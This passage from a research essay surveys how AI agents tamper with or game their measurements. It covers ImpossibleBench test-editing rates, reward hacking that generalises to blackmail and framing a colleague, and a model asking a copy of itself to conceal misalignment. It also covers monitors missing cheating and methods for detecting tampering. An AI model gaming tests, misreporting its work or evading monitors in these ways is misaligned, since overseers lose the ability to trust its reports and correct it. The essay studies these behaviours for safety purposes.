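*The shutdown problem*, an earlier post on the same approach, distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that survives small improvements. Someone who is indifferent between two cups of tea will take whichever comes with a penny, but someone torn between two careers usually won't let a penny decide the matter. The older method's balancing reward has to be exactly right, and the agent has to recalculate it whenever its prospects change, because the slightest imbalance gives it a motive to act. With a preferential gap, the reward can be slightly off without giving the agent that motive.

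*A shutdown problem proposal* replaces conditional probabilities with interventions, the do-operations of causal models, and argues that this stops an agent from using the button to improve its luck. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead gives an AI the goal of being shut down. Soares and colleagues had raised the danger that such an AI would manipulate people into pressing the button, but *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that designers can overcome this.

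None of these would by itself fix the robot at the bar. Every evening in the wristband example takes the same number of steps, so Thornley's restriction allows the robot to prefer any evening to any other, including the one in which everybody gets a wristband. Indifference methods cover more cases because the event can be anything the agent's reward depends on, not just an off-switch. They still apply directly to a marker that the agent hands out itself, provided that the designers can find a suitable default or a rare event the agent cannot influence, and that they reward the agent separately for finding out the truth.

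## What trained systems do when they can alter the measurement

The robot at the bar is hypothetical, and its inventors specified its reward and probabilities. Trained AI systems face similar situations in practice, most often when they write software. The hidden variable is whether a program does what its user wants, and the marker is whether it passes a set of tests. Each test runs the program on an example and compares the result with an expected answer. A coding agent often has permission to edit the file that contains the tests, so, like the robot, it can change the marker during its ordinary work.

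### Tests that no correct program can pass

A program that passes its tests may be correct or may merely fit the tests, and somebody has to read the code to find out. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this doubt by altering the expected answers in programming tests so that they contradict the task's written description. If a function should return 4 for some input, a *one-off* change makes the test expect 5. A *conflicting* change keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one beside it. Any program that passes must violate the description, so the share of tasks an agent passes is its cheating rate. The equivalent at the bar would be an evening when only minors come, so that every drink the robot serves is a mistake.

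The benchmark has 103 short, self-contained problems and 349 repairs to real software projects. For the repairs, the researchers checked that neither the known correct solution nor an empty one passed the altered tests. The agents could read the tests and, in the repair tasks, edit them, though they were told not to. They were also told to stop and report any test that looked wrong. They could submit several times, and after each attempt they saw which tests had failed.

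OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off repairs and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed about half of the conflicting repairs. The models cheated much less on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off versions.

On the conflicting repairs, editing the tests made up more than 79 percent of the cheating by the Claude models and by the open model Qwen3-Coder. The OpenAI models also wrote programs that recognised a particular test, or that gave different answers to the same input on successive calls. Editing a test is tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it. A program that recognises a test exploits the test's gaps without changing it, which they call gaming.

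These rates come from tasks that cannot be completed honestly, so they do not show how often the same models cheat on tasks that can. Zhong and colleagues also found some cheating on the unaltered benchmarks. They used automatic monitors to look for it in successful runs, then read some of the flagged runs and found that most were real cases. The models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy repairs than on those of hard ones, so difficulty was not the main reason they cheated. The need to understand a complicated project in order to cheat on it may explain this pattern.

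The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the agents cheated. On the conflicting short problems, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85 percent of the time when told only to follow the description and leave the tests alone. When the researchers also told them to stop and explain any flawed test, and not to shape the code around it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent. The wording did not significantly change scores on the unaltered problems. On the repairs, however, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

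### Training a model on faulty tests

ImpossibleBench measures models after training. Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. They found that models that learned the exploits also misbehaved elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model.

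Researchers gave a model 103 programming problems with wrong tests, based on ImpossibleBench, and rewarded it for passing. They knew the tests were wrong, but the reward depended only on the test results. The model could get a pass by stopping the program before any test ran, or by writing the expected answers into it. The prompt contained hints about these exploits. The model did not learn to use them in every run, but when it did, it was exploiting the tests on nearly every problem by the end of training, which took only 24 steps.

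Jose and Stastny then put the models into scenarios unrelated to coding tests. In one, the model is a trading assistant that learns its role will grow if one more human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate the violation. In another, it could use blackmail to prevent the introduction of a system that detects misaligned AI behaviour. An automated auditor also probed the models in longer conversations. Models that had learned to exploit the tests behaved worse across these evaluations, while models that never learned to do so showed no such change.

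The researchers prevented most of this with *inoculation prompting*, adding a short statement to the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. The model still learned the exploits, but it behaved about as well in the other scenarios as models that had never learned them. Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested, so the remedy may depend on the model or the training set-up.

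### One model, three time horizons

Altered markers also make it harder to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports such results as a *50 percent time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

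The hidden variable in this case is whether the model did a task within its rules, and the marker is the score. The model could influence the score from inside the test environment, and METR could tell a real success from a false one only if it detected the exploit. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. By this standard, it found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon therefore depends heavily on what METR does with those runs:

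| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. A time horizon summarises success rates across tasks of different lengths, so a few more successes on the longest tasks can raise it a lot. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, but this is not the ratio of dishonest to honest successes. Counting every exploit as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have completed some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs can also distort the estimate, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that affect it most.

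METR had to rely on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Inspectors for coding agents

METR usually counts a detected exploit as a failure instead of a success. This corrects the measurement, which is half of what the human check does when it takes a wristband from a minor. But the correction comes after the model has finished, so it gives the model no reason to behave differently.

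Zhong and colleagues tested a closer equivalent of the inspector, a language model monitor that read the record of a run and judged whether the agent had cheated. Two Claude models in this role caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the short problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on the software repairs. In one missed case, the agent wrote code that contradicted the task, and the monitor accepted its explanation that the code kept the software compatible with older versions.

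Such a monitor can cover every run, but unlike the human at the bar, it makes mistakes. Zhong and colleagues attached no penalty to getting caught, so their figures measure detection and are little evidence about deterrence. At the bar, a monitor that looked at everyone but missed half the robot's mistakes would not deter it, because a one-drink penalty changes the robot's policy only when the checking rate is above three in four.

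Monitoring may also become less informative as models change. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies through its monitoring. METR could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer signs of misconduct, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, which would pressure the model to hide its intentions there.

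Other safeguards limit the agent's control over the marker, as though someone else gave out the wristbands. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the cheating rate on the repairs fell almost to zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests. Hiding the tests also made the agents worse at the ordinary tasks, but their performance on these recovered when they could read the tests without being able to change them. Read-only access helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing, but it did not stop an agent from writing a program that recognised the tests.

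Across all the models, letting an agent try again after a failed submission raised the pass rate on ordinary repairs from 80 to 83 percent, but it also raised the cheating rate on conflicting repairs from 33 to 38 percent. The researchers therefore let agents end the run by flagging the task for a human instead of trying again. GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting repairs fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Flagging a task resembles asking for ID because it passes the question to someone who can find out the truth. Unlike the robot, an agent received no explicit penalty for doing so.

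None of these safeguards uses the indifference methods, which would leave the agent able to change the marker but alter what it gains by doing so.

### Telling real successes from fake ones

A different approach is to let the agent alter its measurements and train a detector to recognise when it has. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing such detectors. Each example has several measurements of the same hidden result. The detector has to distinguish a *real positive*, where all the measurements are good because the result is good, from a *fake positive*, where they are all good but the result is bad. It can learn from a *trusted set*, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger *untrusted set*, in which they are sometimes wrong and the errors are not labelled.

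In the simplest dataset, each example is a short program about a diamond in a vault. The hidden variable, known only to the researchers, is whether the diamond is still there after a robber and a protector have acted. Three markers measure the shine, hardness and name of what the vault contains. The robber can replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, and other actions can falsify the shine and name measurements.

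The most successful technique uses examples of failed tampering. If the hardness measurement indicates a diamond and the other two do not, something has probably interfered with it. Roger and colleagues first train a language model to predict all the measurements. They then train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish examples with inconsistent measurements from trusted ones. If tampering leaves a recognisable trace in that activity, the classifier may also detect tampering that succeeded completely.

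At the bar, this would require more than one marker, because a wristband alone has nothing to be inconsistent with. Suppose adults also had a stamp on the hand and a tick on the guest list, and the robot sometimes forged all three but sometimes missed one. The designers could then learn what a forgery looks like from customers who had a wristband but no stamp.

Each detector is scored by the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the diamonds, four techniques beat the simple baselines. The technique based on inconsistent measurements also did best on a collection of stories in which an AI with a profit target either earns the money or deceives the auditor.

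The dataset closest to everyday practice gave the worst results. Its hidden variable is whether a program is correct, and its markers are the program's test results. In one example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first, but passes because its only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No technique performed nearly as well as a detector trained on the true answers, and the simple baselines did better than the specialised methods. The underlying model could not predict the test results well, so it contains little information that a detector could use. The dataset also contains no strong traces of failed tampering.

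Roger and colleagues wrote or commissioned all the tampering themselves, so no agent learned to tamper in order to score well. An agent that did might leave different traces, or none. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tried ACE, a method that puts Armstrong's idea of concept extrapolation into practice and does not need the untrusted measurements.

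ACE trains two classifiers on the same labelled examples. For the bar, these would be the records from the training concert, where age and wristbands always match. ACE then runs both classifiers on unlabelled examples from the new setting, picks the ones they disagree on most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those. Ideally, one classifier learns to recognise wristbands and the other learns to recognise adults.

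Someone still has to decide which classifier is correct. In the tampering datasets, an agent has no reason to fake a good result it has already achieved, so if the classifiers disagree, the result must be bad and the classifier that labels it bad is correct. Similarly, the robot never takes a wristband away from an adult, so if the classifiers disagreed about a customer, that customer would nearly always be a minor with a wristband.

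Daniels and colleagues reran the diamonds and the stories. The technique based on inconsistent measurements was again the best, scoring 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within a percentage point of it on the diamonds and fell short on the stories, but beat the simple baselines by a wide margin. Because ACE doesn't use the untrusted measurements, it might still work against an agent skilful enough never to leave a failed attempt behind.

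ACE requires the designers to estimate how often the two concepts give different answers in the new setting, and in experiments with other data it did poorly when the estimate was too high. The classifiers can also meet its requirements by disagreeing about something irrelevant, such as who is wearing a hat.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is more general because it doesn't assume what form the problem takes. It flags any case where a model's internal activity differs substantially from its activity in trusted cases. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many versions of the technique. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks, and the researchers consider the technique unready for high-stakes use.

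### Raters who see part of the work

Much training relies on people's judgements of a model's conduct, but they often see only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software. The hidden variable is whether the installation worked, and the marker is the log the user reads afterwards. The assistant can suppress error messages. If the user takes a clean log as a good sign, they will prefer a failed installation with a hidden error to one with a visible error, and training on that preference teaches the assistant to hide errors.

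In their analysis, the rater judges a course of events by its *apparent return*. This is the average reward over everything that the rater thinks may have happened, given what the rater saw. It can be too high or too low:

> Overestimation = apparent return − true return, if this is positive, and otherwise 0
>
> Underestimation = true return − apparent return, if this is positive, and otherwise 0

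Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such judgements produces a policy that is best by apparent return but not by true return, the policy shows at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy makes the rater overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, the policy gives up some true reward to stop the rater from underestimating it, as when the assistant clutters its log with unnecessary detail.

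The bar example shows deceptive inflation. Suppose a rater sees wrists, drinks, penalties and ID requests, and believes that all adults and no minors have wristbands. For the usual crowd of 600, the appearance policy has an apparent return of 298 points and a true return of 100. Giving everyone a wristband has an apparent return of 594 and a true return of 0. The rater's overestimate rises from 198 points to 594, and training would favour giving everyone a wristband.

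A rater who knew that the robot gives everyone a wristband would not make this mistake. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true returns always match for an ideal reasoner who knows the exact policy, though they consider this case unrealistic.

Designers who know how the rater forms beliefs can sometimes correct for what the rater missed by working back from the judgements to the true return. This improved performance in small proof-of-concept experiments. In other cases the judgements do not contain enough information. The rater at the bar never considers that someone with a wristband might be a minor, so the reward for serving such a person never affects a judgement, and any value for it would fit the data equally well.

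Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world. They do not cover the case where an AI also describes its own results and so controls another marker. They cite 2024 studies of trained models by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, which found deceptive behaviour after training with partial observations or hurried evaluators. Later theory from Friedl and colleagues is more pessimistic, since a model may learn to match its evaluator even if the evaluator made no mistakes in training.

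### Whether the model values the marker

The designers specified the robot's marker reward, but nobody wrote a goal into GPT-5. Its training adjusted a very large network until the outputs scored well. When ImpossibleBench tested it, it was no longer in training and received no reward. A cheating rate therefore describes what a model does under certain instructions. The model may value passing tests, may have misread the request, or may be repeating a habit that earned reward earlier. In the case of the supposed compatibility with older software, Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

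The option to flag a task partly tests whether a model wants passed tests above everything else. Suppose the robot at the bar could end its shift by reporting a problem with the wristbands. Under the marker reward, it would never do so, because it would lose the points from every attendee still to come. GPT-5 and o3 usually flagged the task even though this left the tests failing, so they do not behave like agents that put passing first. Claude Opus 4.1 used the option less, which could mean that it was more strongly attached to passing or that it did not recognise that the task was impossible.

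The effect of the instructions supports a similar reading. A robot with the marker reward would not change its policy if someone explained what wristbands were for, since it already knows. GPT-5 cheated on most of the conflicting short problems, but on almost none when the researchers explained what to do about a bad test. It still cheated on half of the conflicting repairs under equally strict instructions, so a misunderstanding of what people wanted cannot easily explain all of its cheating.

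In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models learned to exploit the tests in the same environment both with and without the inoculation prompt. Only the models that learned without the prompt went on to behave badly in other settings, such as by framing a colleague. Someone who saw only the coding results could not have predicted which models would do this.

A model's stated attitude toward exploiting tests may not predict its later behavior either. Before a model learned to exploit tests, Jose and Stastny also trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present the practice as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's responses were then favorable to the practice, even when challenged, and to examples of its own exploits. But once it had learned to exploit tests, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to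 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, which were meant to break an existing association between exploiting tests and bad conduct, strengthened it instead. Documents that linked the exploits to particular ethical views the model had not previously associated with them did have the predicted effect on later training. The experiments cover one model, one set of coding problems and a few artificial scenarios. In them, the model's expressed opinion of the exploit poorly predicted what it would do after learning the exploit.
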